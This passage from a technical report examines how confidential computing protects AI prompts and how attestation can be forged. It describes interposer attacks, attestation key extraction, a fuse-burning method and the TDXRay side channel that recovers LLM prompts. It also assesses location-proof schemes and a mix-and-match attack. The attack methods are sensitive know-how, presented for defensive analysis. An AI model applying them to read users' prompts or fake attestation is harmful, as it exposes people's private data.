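The result on AMD was narrower. Zen 5 has a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing a confidential VM's encrypted memory. It doesn't hide the encrypted data on the wires between the processor and memory. Chuang's team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. Those keys belonged to the VM's software, and the team did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, which the security processor handles in its local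 memory. Intel's keys are more exposed because the programs that use them keep them in main memory, where an interposer can observe them.

Still, an application's signing key can be valuable. The ephemeral key in an attested TLS connection is the same sort of target, so someone who holds the server may be able to obtain the key that a relay attack needs.

The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential. All of Secret's validating machines shared one master key. The team could extract a single machine's private key, use it to obtain the master key, and read everything the network was meant to hide. This attack didn't use the stolen PCK, so better protection for Intel's signing programs would not have prevented it. Any service that gives all its servers the same long-lived secret has the same problem.

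### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen conversation

Someone who steals the encryption key for one connection can read one conversation. To read another, they have to repeat the attack on a machine they have tampered with.

Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a false quote for an ordinary server that has no memory encryption. The quote passes the client's checks, so the client sends its prompt to a machine whose owner can read it.

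An attacker also needs the tampered machine only once. Buhren and Krachenfels stress that an attacker can extract a key from any suitable processor in private, then use it against targets elsewhere. Guards at the service's own data centre therefore don't protect a client that accepts every genuine chip.

A stolen attestation key still can't decrypt what clients send to honest machines, so the thief has to get clients to connect to the false one. That is hard for an outsider but easy for a dishonest service provider, whose customers already connect to it. A forged quote also identifies the chip the key came from, so a client can refuse it if that chip is missing from a list of approved machines or is known to be compromised. But the theft can go unnoticed for a long time, and *TEE Anchor* points out that even after someone reports it, the chip maker may take a while to revoke the key.

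### What happens to the GPU's attestation

For AI services, the most important demonstration in TEE.fail concerned NVIDIA's GPUs. The team used its forged Intel quotes against dstack, Phala's software for running applications in confidential VMs. It then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in its own machine. Two applications, one of them a front end for a large language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

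The GPU's report was genuine, so the researchers didn't have to break the GPU or steal a key from NVIDIA. But the report did not show that this GPU was doing the work. Clients usually leave that check to software inside the confidential VM. If the VM's quote is false, that software may not be running, or the attacker may have changed it. The GPU's protection therefore depends on the main processor's keys.

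This is a serious weakness for confidential inference, where the prompt ends up on the GPU. A service could advertise Intel and NVIDIA attestation, pass both checks and still process every prompt on unprotected hardware. TEE.fail shows that this is possible but gives no evidence that any provider has done it.

### How the chip makers replied

The researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. Intel and AMD then published short notices.

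AMD says it plans no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack is outside its published threat model (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025). Its notice on TEE.fail four weeks later also announces no mitigations, "since physical vector attacks are out of scope" (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

Intel also declined to treat the attacks as vulnerabilities. It pointed to its own 2021 paper, which explained that this kind of encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and doesn't stop them from altering or replaying data. Intel also disclosed that the security company Fortanix had reported another potential attack, using an interposer to replay old data. *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change Intel's position.

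Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that adds an integrity check to memory, which Intel recommends against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The check is unlikely to help against TEE.fail, because the attacker only listens and alters nothing that it could detect. Intel told Chuang's team that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) can change how existing chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

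The chip makers fairly point out that they stated these limits in advance, though their customers often ignored them. Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use TEEs so that users need not trust whoever runs the machine, and that some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, provided it passes attestation. For those networks, an attacker with physical access is the normal case. The researchers say that people who use TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud".

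Chip makers have not always been so careful in their own promotion. In an early paper, which Buhren and Krachenfels quote, AMD promised that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not read a hosted VM's data. That claim is defensible if the administrator works only through software, but wrong if the administrator can also open the server. A customer reading it would be unlikely to guess that it depends on physical access.

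*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, describes a threat model in which the cloud operator is an enemy when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it houses the hardware. According to the introduction, customers also need not trust technicians who can reach only switched-off machines. Interposers make this distinction between access to switched-off and running machines hard to defend, because a technician can fit one while the server is off and it starts working when the server is back on.

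Intel now advises clients to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and suggests that owners identify which machines are theirs. The advice is sensible, but a client cannot follow it with a standard quote alone.

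## How much harder does a cloud data centre make an attack?

TEE.fail requires both access to a server's memory slots and control of its operating system. In some places one person has both, while in others several people would have to cooperate, and any of them might reveal the attack.

### Who can reach the machine

| Setting | Who can open the server | Who controls the host's software |
|---|---|---|
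| The operator's home | The operator | The operator |
| Rented space in a shared facility | The server's owner and some of the facility's staff | The server's owner |
| A small GPU cloud | Its own staff, and the landlord's staff if it rents the building | Its own staff, or a tenant who rents the whole machine |
| A large cloud company | Authorised technicians | Mostly other teams |

Someone who keeps a server at home can tamper with it at any time. In a shared facility, guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the tenants' machines, but a tenant can still open its own. If the tenant is the service provider that the client wants to check, these measures don't protect the client from it.

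A small GPU cloud is better in this respect, because an AI company that only rents a machine cannot attach an interposer to it. The client depends on the cloud's staff instead. At a small cloud, the engineer who administers the hypervisor may also replace faulty memory.

Large clouds are better documented. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, lists the measures at a Google data centre: armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance, six layers of access control and the destruction of old storage media. According to the essay, Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. Destroying storage media protects customers' files, but the secrets that attestation relies on are in the processor, so what happens to retired processors matters more for attestation.

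TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the essay, but a single lapse by the guards would not usually be enough for it to succeed. The intruder would also need control of the operating system. In a large cloud, the technician and the hypervisor's administrator are usually different people, so the attack would require a conspiracy or a second break-in.

These descriptions of precautions don't show how often employees get round them, so the ranking of the four settings is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

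### Would a large company risk it?

Guards work for the company, so they cannot protect customers from the company itself. For that, customers mostly rely on its reputation. The Ritual essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, as arguing that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

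The argument amounts to a comparison. Tampering pays only if

G > p × L

where G is what the company gains from the data, p is the probability that the tampering becomes public, and L is the business it would then lose. For a large cloud L is enormous. An interposer also raises p, since someone has to obtain it, get it past the guards, fit it to a running service's machine and collect the recordings. A hobbyist with a server at home has almost nothing to lose.

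Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* accepts this reasoning for ordinary business customers, who have a contract with the cloud operator and can sue. Flashbots, which runs TEEs for cryptocurrency trading, thinks most users need only know that the hardware is in a secure Microsoft or Google facility. This view is somewhat more credible because Flashbots helped develop a protocol that proves more than that. However, the cloud operator's contract is with the AI company, and the person typing the prompt usually has no agreement with the operator and may not know which one it is.

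The comparison also assumes that the company makes the decision. An employee or contractor who takes a bribe keeps the money, while the company bears most of the loss. *Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, describes a cloud as a stack of businesses, in which one may make the hardware, another run the building where it is assembled, and a third maintain the software. The customer knows the reputation of the company at the top, but someone further down may have access to the machine.

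A secret government order also makes exposure less likely, because staff may not speak about it, and it lets the company say afterwards that it had no choice. G varies greatly between targets. Most people's prompts are worth little to a cloud company, but those of a foreign ministry or a firm negotiating a merger could be worth a lot to someone willing to pay an insider.

### Attacks that leave the case closed

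The cloud operator's administrators can control the hypervisor without physical access to the server, so locks and cameras around it do not stop them. Cloud operators check employees' backgrounds and audit their access, but a client cannot verify these controls, which *AMD SEV-SNP* calls "administrative rather than cryptographic".

Confidential VMs are supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* covers the AMD attacks below in its survey of earlier work. For Intel, the main examples are *TDXdown* and *TDXploit* (2025).

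| Attack | What the host does | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler and WeSee (AMD, 2024) | Sends the VM interrupts at chosen moments | The VM's own interrupt handlers undermine its integrity | Stricter separation inside the VM |
| CacheWarp (AMD, 2024) | Exploits a faulty processor instruction | Part of the VM returns to an earlier state, which the host can use to corrupt it | AMD update |
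| StackWarp (AMD, 2026) | Disturbs the processor's handling of a program's stack | The host diverts the program or corrupts its data | AMD update |
| TDXdown (Intel, 2024) | Lowers the processor's frequency to evade a defence | The host follows the VM instruction by instruction | Intel fixed one flaw and left the other to applications |
| TDXploit (Intel, 2025) | Gets round the improved defence and times cache operations | The host recovers encryption keys and one-time-password secrets | The researchers call for further defences |

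The Intel attacks use *single-stepping*. The host interrupts the VM after every instruction and observes what has changed, such as which memory the program just used. TDX switches to a protective mode when it detects signs of this, but TDXdown evaded this detection. Intel fixed the problem in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, according to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*. That version stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time, but TDXploit later showed another way to single-step. Google acknowledges in its review of TDX 1.5 that both attacks bypassed the defences.

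Single-stepping is slow. *TDXploit* takes one step every 3.7 milliseconds, or about 270 instructions a second, so it suits short, valuable operations such as signing. The researchers also recovered a full AES key by timing the cache during 8,986 encryptions. That attack worked on a version of AES that uses lookup tables, which is a standard benchmark but is avoided by careful programmers. Stealing the one-time-password secret is more worrying because it needed only one observation.

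Some flaws gave the host much more access. Clouds move running VMs between machines for maintenance, and in certain versions of Intel's module, a malicious host receiving a VM could mark it as open to debugging. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), this gave the host complete access to the VM's private memory. Even if the owner had correctly verified before the move that debugging was off, the host could still have read that memory afterwards. The flaw affects only VMs that allow migration.

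The cloud operator also supplies data and code that the VM uses. At startup, a VM reads ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML puts malicious programs in these tables. According to the Ritual essay, such a program can read and write the VM's private memory, and Google does not publish signed reference values that would let a customer detect altered tables. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs start with, but not the source code, so outsiders have to reverse engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

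Trail of Bits found the same weakness in WhatsApp's private AI service. It also found that a malicious insider at Meta could make the VM load extra code through a settings file that the measurement did not cover, and the quote would still have looked valid. Meta fixed both flaws before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

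Fitting an interposer in a large data centre involves several people and leaves a device behind. But an attack through altered startup tables may need only one administrator with the right privileges, which is why the Ritual essay ranks it among the least conspicuous attacks.

### Reading prompts from the hypervisor

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack most directly relevant to AI services. The attack recovered users' prompts from a language model running inside Intel TDX, without physical access or breaking the encryption. Some of the researchers work at Google, a cloud operator.

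Before a language model processes a prompt, a program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a number for each one in a table. The host cannot read that table, but it can find out which part the program is using.

1. The host blocks the VM's access to chosen pages of memory, which TDX permits for maintenance. When the VM tries to use a blocked page, the hypervisor receives an alert naming the page. It unblocks that page and waits for the next alert.
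2. To narrow the location down further, the host times its own attempts to read the same memory. It gets no data, but the delay shows whether the VM has recently used a particular 64-byte block.
3. The host matches the sequence of blocks to entries in the token table and so reconstructs the text.

The attacker first has to map where the table's entries are in memory, by sending prompts of known words and watching which pages the VM uses. This took about six hours for Meta's Llama 3.2 model, and the map remains valid until the program restarts. Once the attacker has the map, one pass over a prompt is enough.

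The team tested the attack on 500 single-sentence questions. The recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original on average for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3, and more than half of the prompts were recovered perfectly. In a second test with invented personal profiles, the host obtained complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models were small, the VM had one processor core, and everything ran on the main processor under a single program, llama.cpp. The accuracy figures also apply only when the attacker's preparation has succeeded. A busy commercial server with different software would probably be harder to attack. But moving the model to a GPU would not help by itself, because services typically split text into tokens on the main processor.

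Developers can defend against this leak with a lookup table whose access pattern is the same for every word. In the team's tests, this made each lookup 52 to 369 times slower, but a lookup still took only microseconds, so for short prompts, running the model takes most of the time. Fixing the underlying cache leaks requires changes to the hardware.

### A key from any chip

An AI company could advertise that it runs on a large cloud with Intel's protection, but instead extract a key from a used server in a workshop and use it to sign false quotes for ordinary machines anywhere. The cloud's guards could not prevent this, because the attacker never goes near the cloud's building.

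More generally, if A is the set of chips that a client accepts, then

cost of a false quote = lowest cost of extracting a key from any chip in A

When A contains every genuine chip, the attack costs roughly as much as a second-hand server and the equipment to attack it. When A contains only the chips on one cloud's fleet list (a list of the individual machines that a service may use), the attacker has to get a key from one of those chips. The guards raise the cost only in this second case. By the same formula, spreading a service over many hosting companies doesn't help with secrecy, because each additional company gives the attacker more chips to choose from.

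AMD's Zen 3 server chips, sold as EPYC Milan, can be attacked with software alone. Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that assumes control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management controller. The attack uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the security processor.

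The chip stores the root secret behind its attestation keys in 256 fuses, which the hardware makes unreadable after startup. But Shen and Qin's code could still burn fuses, and burning a fuse a second time changes nothing. They burned one fuse, restarted the machine and checked whether its attestation key had changed. If it had, the bit had been 0; otherwise, it was already 1. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole secret.

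AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But fixing the flaw does little to protect a client, because the secret yields valid keys for every firmware version, including fixed ones. Any owner of a Milan server can carry out the attack at home, and a cloud administrator with the necessary access could do so without opening the case. A fleet list would exclude the home server but would not stop the administrator, so a cautious client would refuse Milan chips altogether.

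Auditors have treated accepting any genuine chip as a serious flaw in a real service. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists attestation "not bound to Meta-specific machines" among its eight high-severity findings. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed the service, judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public logs include device identifiers. That judgement is reasonable for chips outside Meta's data centres but too strong for those inside, where Meta's staff hold the machines.

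Blockchain networks drew the same conclusion after WireTap and TEE.fail. WireTap advised them not to let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already restricted admission by some means besides attestation or started to.

A fleet list doesn't stop an insider from extracting a key from one listed machine and using it to sign false quotes elsewhere until the cloud provider notices and removes that machine from the list. The provider also has to remove processors from the list once they leave the building, or whoever buys them could still use their keys.

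### Which adversaries does it keep out?

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri would use Google's Gemini models, with some of the processing apparently in Google's data centres. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the protection is probably good enough to keep Google and Apple from reading users' data, but he leaves open whether it would stop Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence.

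Green is more worried about what happens when private inference works. An AI agent that can read someone's messages and search the web may put private facts into its searches. A stranger may trick it into sending data out, or a government may require it to report its user. Encrypting the server's memory prevents none of these, because the software is following instructions from its designer or an attacker.

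The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is less confident about the operator. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own physically protected hardware. ANSSI still recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence, particularly against other customers on the same machine.

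Green and ANSSI disagree less than it seems, because they focus on different threats. Green is mainly concerned with companies that want to use everyone's data, and reading millions of conversations would require tampering on a scale that is hard to hide. ANSSI is concerned with an administrator who targets a specific victim. TDXRay supports ANSSI's concern, since one administrator with a modified hypervisor might be able to read a particular customer's prompts.

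A service that publishes its software and lets the client check each attestation quote gives users evidence about the code, though not about the administrator. ANSSI therefore goes too far when it says that users can never meaningfully attest a "confidential service" run by a cloud provider.

A data centre's physical security is harder to rely on when the attacker is a state. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers whether TEEs could help verify an international treaty on AI. She accepts that cameras and locked cages help deter a rogue employee in normal circumstances. But a government trying to cheat on a treaty might already control the data centre and have influence over the chip maker, in which case the people guarding the server would be working for the attacker.

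## How can a client tell that a server belongs to a named cloud?

A cloud's guards protect a client only if the client's server is in the cloud's data centre. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, anyone could run Google's published VM firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get a quote that looked exactly like one from a Google data centre.

Four schemes now try to tell the two apart. In each of them, someone other than the chip maker vouches for the machine.

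| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | How a machine leaves the list | Who can use it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud operator, by certifying a TPM | The owner, and the software the host started with | The design assumes that the operator clears the keys | Researchers, as a prototype |
| Google's provenance checks | Google | The owner, and the region or zone | Google's guide gives no procedure | Anyone checking a TDX machine at Google |
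| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner, or a company signing for it | The owner | Expiry or a factory reset | Owners can prepare, but the first tool does not sign |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Several member companies | One machine in one building | Members revoke it | Anyone with an Intel or AMD quote |

### A second signature, from the cloud operator

Rezabek and colleagues built DCEA around two signed reports. The client traces the first, the ordinary quote, back to Intel. It traces the second, which comes from a TPM, back to the cloud operator, which has certified that TPM's permanent key. The client trusts the operator to certify only TPMs in its own buildings and not to tamper with the hardware, but does not have to trust the operator's software to protect secrets.

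Two genuine reports could still come from different machines, so most of the protocol is for checking that both came from the same one. The method depends on who runs the hypervisor.

In the *managed* case, the cloud operator runs the vTPM, which records the confidential VM's startup in numbered *platform configuration registers* (PCRs). The processor records the same startup for the quote. The client, or software inside the VM, compares the two records: PCR 0 with MRTD, PCRs 1 and 7 with RTMR0, PCRs 2 to 5 with RTMR1, and PCRs 8 to 15 with RTMR2. The raw values don't always agree, so the software may have to rebuild them from the startup log. The prototype uses Intel because AMD's reports have nothing like the RTMRs.

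A client that finds a match here is still relying largely on the operator's word. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the vTPM as software that Google manages, so Google can influence what the vTPM signs.

Azure already certifies its vTPMs under a Microsoft root, which in effect certifies that the VM runs in Azure. But Azure puts its own software layer between the hypervisor and the customer's system. The hardware quote measures that layer, while the vTPM measures the customer's system, so a client has little to compare between the two.

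In the *bare-metal* case, a customer rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor. The cloud's guards still protect the machine, but the customer could use the software underneath the confidential VM to deceive clients. The protocol therefore relies on the server's physical TPM.

1. As the host starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures it into the physical TPM. According to Flashbots, the early launch code goes into PCR 17, and the host's operating system and vTPM program go into PCR 18.
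2. The vTPM creates a signing key and *seals* it to PCRs 17 and 18, meaning that the key works only while those registers hold the approved values. Anyone who starts the server with a modified hypervisor or vTPM changes the values and loses the use of the key.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the vTPM key's public half. This links the vTPM key to the cloud operator's certificate.
4. The client sends a nonce n. The vTPM signs it together with its register values, and the confidential VM requests a quote with

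   report data = H(K ‖ n)

   where K is the public half of the vTPM key.
5. The client follows one chain of signatures to Intel and the other to the cloud operator. It then computes H(K ‖ n) itself, compares the result with the quote, and checks that the registers agree with each other and with the approved values.

Two servers that start the same software have the same register values, so matching registers do not identify a machine. The cloud operator's certificate identifies the TPM, and the register comparison is supposed to show that the confidential VM runs on the same server as that TPM.

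The bare-metal version also lets a client compare the hypervisor with a published version and refuse one modified to spy on the VM, like the one in TDXRay. No list of machines can provide this check. It works only if the hypervisor's source is open to inspection. It also covers only what the server started with, so it misses an intruder who exploits a bug in the running hypervisor, which leaves PCRs 17 and 18 unchanged.

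### The prototype and the security proof

Rezabek's team built its prototype on Google Cloud because, of the five large providers it compared, only Google offered both managed and bare-metal TDX with access to a TPM. Over 500 runs of each part, a vTPM report took about 0.3 seconds, a TDX quote on Google Cloud 0.05 seconds and the comparison 0.2 seconds. The team estimated the total at roughly 0.6 seconds.

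That total applies to the managed case. For the stronger version, the physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and a quote on a bare-metal machine outside Google's cloud took 1.1 seconds, so the same sum comes to nearly two seconds. The paper's description of the TPM tests mentions both Google Cloud and the French hosting company OVH, so it is unclear whose machines produced those figures. Either delay is tolerable once per session, and the two reports can be generated in parallel.

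The security proof compares DCEA with an imaginary TEE that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud, and concludes that no outside observer could tell the two apart, even if an attacker controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or supply chain, that the chip makers' keys are safe, and that the TPM's certificates are correct. One step also relies on a conjecture from the underlying mathematical framework.

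The certificates are also a practical problem. DCEA needs the cloud operator to certify its physical TPMs, which the researchers call their main assumption for adoption. Yet in the bare-metal part of the proof, the TPM's manufacturer signs the certificates, which shows that the TPM is genuine but not whose building it is in.

### An attacker with two machines

Suppose a company sells a confidential chatbot and tells users it runs in Google's cloud. The company actually runs the approved software on a server at home, with an interposer attached, and rents one bare-metal server from Google to supply the TPM evidence. Rezabek and colleagues call this a *mix-and-match* attack.

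The home server's vTPM has key K₁, and the rented server's has K₂. The client sends its nonce n, and the home processor signs a quote containing H(K₁ ‖ n). The attacker forwards n to the rented server and returns a report signed with K₂. The client computes H(K₂ ‖ n), which doesn't match the hash in the quote, so it doesn't send its prompt.

The attacker could instead return a report signed with K₁, but Google never certified the home server's TPM. Copying the secret half of K₂ to the home server also fails, because the key is sealed to the rented server.

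However, the published protocol does not seem to rule out another attack. The confidential VM cannot check which vTPM is in its own machine. In the formal version of DCEA, it requests a TPM report from the host and hashes whatever key comes with it. On the home server, the attacker controls the host and can supply K₂. The quote then contains H(K₂ ‖ n), as the client expects.

| Client's check | VM hashes the home key K₁ | Attacker supplies the rented key K₂ |
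|---|---|---|
| Intel's signature on the quote | Passes | Passes |
| Cloud operator's certificate for the TPM | Passes | Passes |
| Nonce in both reports | Passes | Passes |
| Hash of the vTPM key | **Fails** | Passes |
| Registers match | Passes | Passes |
| Processor belongs to the certified server (not a listed step in DCEA) | Fails | **Fails** |

The registers match because the attacker starts the same approved software on both servers. If the rented server's vTPM accepts requests only from VMs on its own machine, the attacker can run a copy of the chatbot's VM there and use it to request the report.

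Sealing does not prevent this, because the rented server has the key and is in the approved state. The attacker can forward a question to that server and return its answer without moving the key. Rezabek and colleagues argue that sealing does prevent it, since a relayed request would reach a machine that either lacks the key or cannot unlock it.

The home processor's identifier, the PPID, which Intel's certificate ties to the quote, can reveal the attack. The paper mentions this identifier as part of a machine's unique identity, but none of the client's listed steps compares it with anything. The cloud operator could fix this by publishing which processor belongs with which TPM. The measured software on the rented server could also include its own processor's identifier in the data the TPM signs. Flashbots suggests time limits as well, since a relayed answer travels further and takes longer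 to arrive. Without an addition like these, the claim that DCEA defeats mix-and-match attacks looks too strong.

### If someone has already extracted the chip's key

An attacker with an extracted attestation key doesn't need to run the approved software at home. They can write a quote with the expected measurements and H(K₂ ‖ n), sign it with the key, and attach the rented server's TPM report. Every check listed in DCEA then passes. DCEA's security proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures.

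Rezabek and colleagues point out that if the TPM part fails, the client still has the ordinary guarantees of a TEE. But a sound TPM does not protect the client against a forged quote, because the client relies on the quote to learn what the confidential VM has hashed.

However, the forger cannot choose the PPID. A client that checks the PPID against the cloud operator's fleet list therefore still rejects a key from a second-hand server, but it does not reject one from a listed machine.

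So if someone extracts the key, the binding alone fails, and the remaining protection comes from the list. The simpler schemes, which are little more than a list, are therefore better than they first appear.

### Google's public list of hosts

Google's version requires no TPM. Google's guide *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how a client takes the PPID from the certificate that comes with the quote and looks it up in a public registry. If the machine is Google's, the registry returns a short record with the machine's location and the time Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The guide's example gives the location as "us-central1", a region with several data centres, so the record does not identify the building.

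The home server from the worked example fails this check because its identifier is in the evidence that Intel signed. The attacker has no second report to combine with that evidence.

Google also ties the quote to one virtual machine. It hashes the VM's instance number, project number and zone and puts the result in the quote's MROWNER field. A client that knows those details can confirm that the quote came from that VM. The hypervisor fills in this field, so the check is useful only when Google runs the hypervisor. A customer running their own hypervisor on a bare-metal server could put another VM's hash there.

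The guide demonstrates all this from inside the VM, where the tool gets the VM's details from a local Google service. A remote user would need the service provider to supply those details.

Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software and says a single web request now shows whether a quote comes from a Google host or "potentially someone's basement". Flashbots would have preferred a method any hosting company could adopt, but this one is available today.

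Google's guide does not explain how a server leaves the registry. Deleting the record would work only for clients that look it up each time instead of keeping an old copy. A client can also refuse machines with an old timestamp, but the timestamp shows when Google last dealt with the certificates, not when somebody last saw the server in its rack.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

Intel's scheme does much the same for any owner. A Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named organisation. The owner or a company acting for it signs the endorsement, rather than Intel. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), who all work at Intel, set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft for the IETF.

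Each processor has a permanent registration number, the PRID, which the cloud operator records when it buys the server. When the server first starts, it generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), and Intel signs a manifest linking the PIID to the server's processors. The operator checks those processors against its inventory and then signs the endorsement for that PIID. Later, the client compares the PIID in the quote with the one in the endorsement.

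The endorsement contains the owner's name, preferably as an internet domain, but no region or building. The client also has to decide whose signature to accept, because a company could produce a valid endorsement for a server in its own basement. Bronk and colleagues leave this decision to the client. They require the checking software to report the owner's name without letting it affect whether the endorsement passes. They also recommend that the software report who signed, because the signer and the owner can differ.

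Removing a machine is harder than adding one because the draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. It therefore requires each endorsement to have an expiry date. Intel's software sets this to five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. An operator could issue endorsements for each part of its fleet under a separate certificate, but revoking one would cancel the endorsements of every machine in that part.

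The main remedy when a server changes hands is a factory reset, which gives it a new PIID. The old endorsement then no longer matches anything the server can produce. This works well if the operator resets the server before selling it, but it doesn't help if the server is stolen, because the thief won't reset it.

It also protects less against stolen keys than *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests. According to the essay, a reset makes old endorsements invalid, so quotes forged under the old identity fail. But someone who has extracted the server's old signing key still has the old certificate, which contains the old PIID. A forged quote with that certificate would match the old endorsement until the endorsement expires or Intel revokes the certificate. The client is safe only if it requires a recent endorsement.

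Unlike DCEA, POE provides no evidence about the hypervisor. The PIID is designed to stay the same through security updates, so owners don't have to sign again after each one.

With POE, a small hosting company could vouch for its servers on the same terms as Google or Microsoft, but the tools are at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announces the first release of Intel's endorsement generator, which extracts the identifiers but does not yet produce signed endorsements.

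### The Proof of Cloud alliance

A group of companies called the Proof of Cloud alliance keeps its own registry of processors and the facilities that house them, rather than waiting for cloud operators to vouch for their machines. The alliance shares its name with the paper on DCEA. Its members include Phala, Flashbots, Secret Network and Nillion, according to *Proof of Cloud*, an account by iExec, which is also a member. Most members build blockchain or privacy services on rented servers.

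Members of the alliance inspect data centres in person, looking for protections such as guards and biometric locks, and link a processor's identifier to the building. zkVerify (2025), also a member, explains that several members must check and sign each entry and that the registry is append-only. The alliance thus vouches that a particular machine was in a particular building at the time of the check, which is more than the other schemes vouch for.

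At the first official ceremony, held during the Devconnect conference, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the TDX quotes as they arrived, and compared hashes of the results. zkVerify's account does not mention anyone standing beside the servers.

That detail matters because an inspector who sees a server in a rack and receives a valid quote can't assume that the quote came from that server. If the server's owner controls the connection, the quote could come from another machine, much as in the mix-and-match attack. The inspector has to make sure that the challenge goes into the machine in front of them and that the answer comes from it.

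Anyone can query the registry with *verifiers*, software published by the Proof of Cloud Alliance. It accepts a quote or an identifier and returns only whether the machine is on the list, without the address or the date of the inspection. The software sends Intel quotes to a service run by Phala and AMD reports to one run by Nillion, so a client using it relies on alliance members whose businesses depend on the results. The members also control the list, since the alliance governs and maintains the database. A client could reduce this dependence by verifying the quote on its own and using the registry only to check the identifier.

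Phala says its customers can detect relocated or compromised hardware and revoke it immediately. Revocation may well be quick once somebody reports a problem, but detection is doubtful, because moving a server doesn't change its quotes and an inspector has no way of knowing about a move made after the inspection. In an append-only registry, a revocation has to be added as a new entry, so a client with an old copy of the list would miss it.

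### The operator's word

Under all four schemes, the client has to trust a specific operator's claims and guards, rather than trust any operator. Under the alliance scheme, the client also has to trust the inspectors.

If a dishonest manager at a cloud company sold a working server to a spy and left it on the inventory, the server would still appear to belong to the cloud. Its quotes would be genuine, its PPID would still be in the registry, and its endorsement would not expire for years. Its TPM would move with it, so DCEA's checks would pass too. Flashbots accepts that these proofs are a snapshot and depend on the operator's records and maintenance. Large clouds presumably track their servers closely, but the client has to trust that too.

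The trade-off is still worthwhile for most users, because a forger now needs a chip from the fleet of a named company with a reputation to lose. Apple and Meta, which publish records of the machines behind their own AI services, ask users to accept a similar trade-off.

Rezabek and colleagues propose combining POE with DCEA. The endorsement would show who owns the processor, and the TPM would show which hypervisor the server started with. To stop a mix-and-match attack, the client would also need to know that the endorsed processor and the TPM are in the same server.

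### What the evidence gives away

When a client learns where its server is, it also learns things that the service provider may prefer to keep private. Rezabek and colleagues report that a vTPM's certificates often include the cloud region and zone. Flashbots reports that at Google they also include the project and the VM's number. A competitor could use this information to find out which cloud a company rents from and where.

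Machine identifiers let clients track servers. Two clients can compare quotes to tell whether they used the same server, and one client can follow a server for months. An endorsement also reveals the owner's name. Bronk and colleagues advise anyone who distributes endorsements to untrusted parties to consider whether this is acceptable, and note that a factory reset prevents further tracking by changing the PIID. The identifier could also help an attacker with a contact inside the data centre, since it narrows the search from a whole fleet to one machine.

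Looking up an identifier in Google's registry can also show Google the client's internet address and which server the client is checking. A POE avoids this because it is a signed document that the service provider can send with the quote.

The DCEA paper suggests comparing the two reports inside the confidential VM and releasing only a yes or no. This hides the region, but the client still receives the PPID if the quote comes with its usual certificate. The answer is also only as trustworthy as the quote, since someone with an extracted attestation key can forge a "yes".

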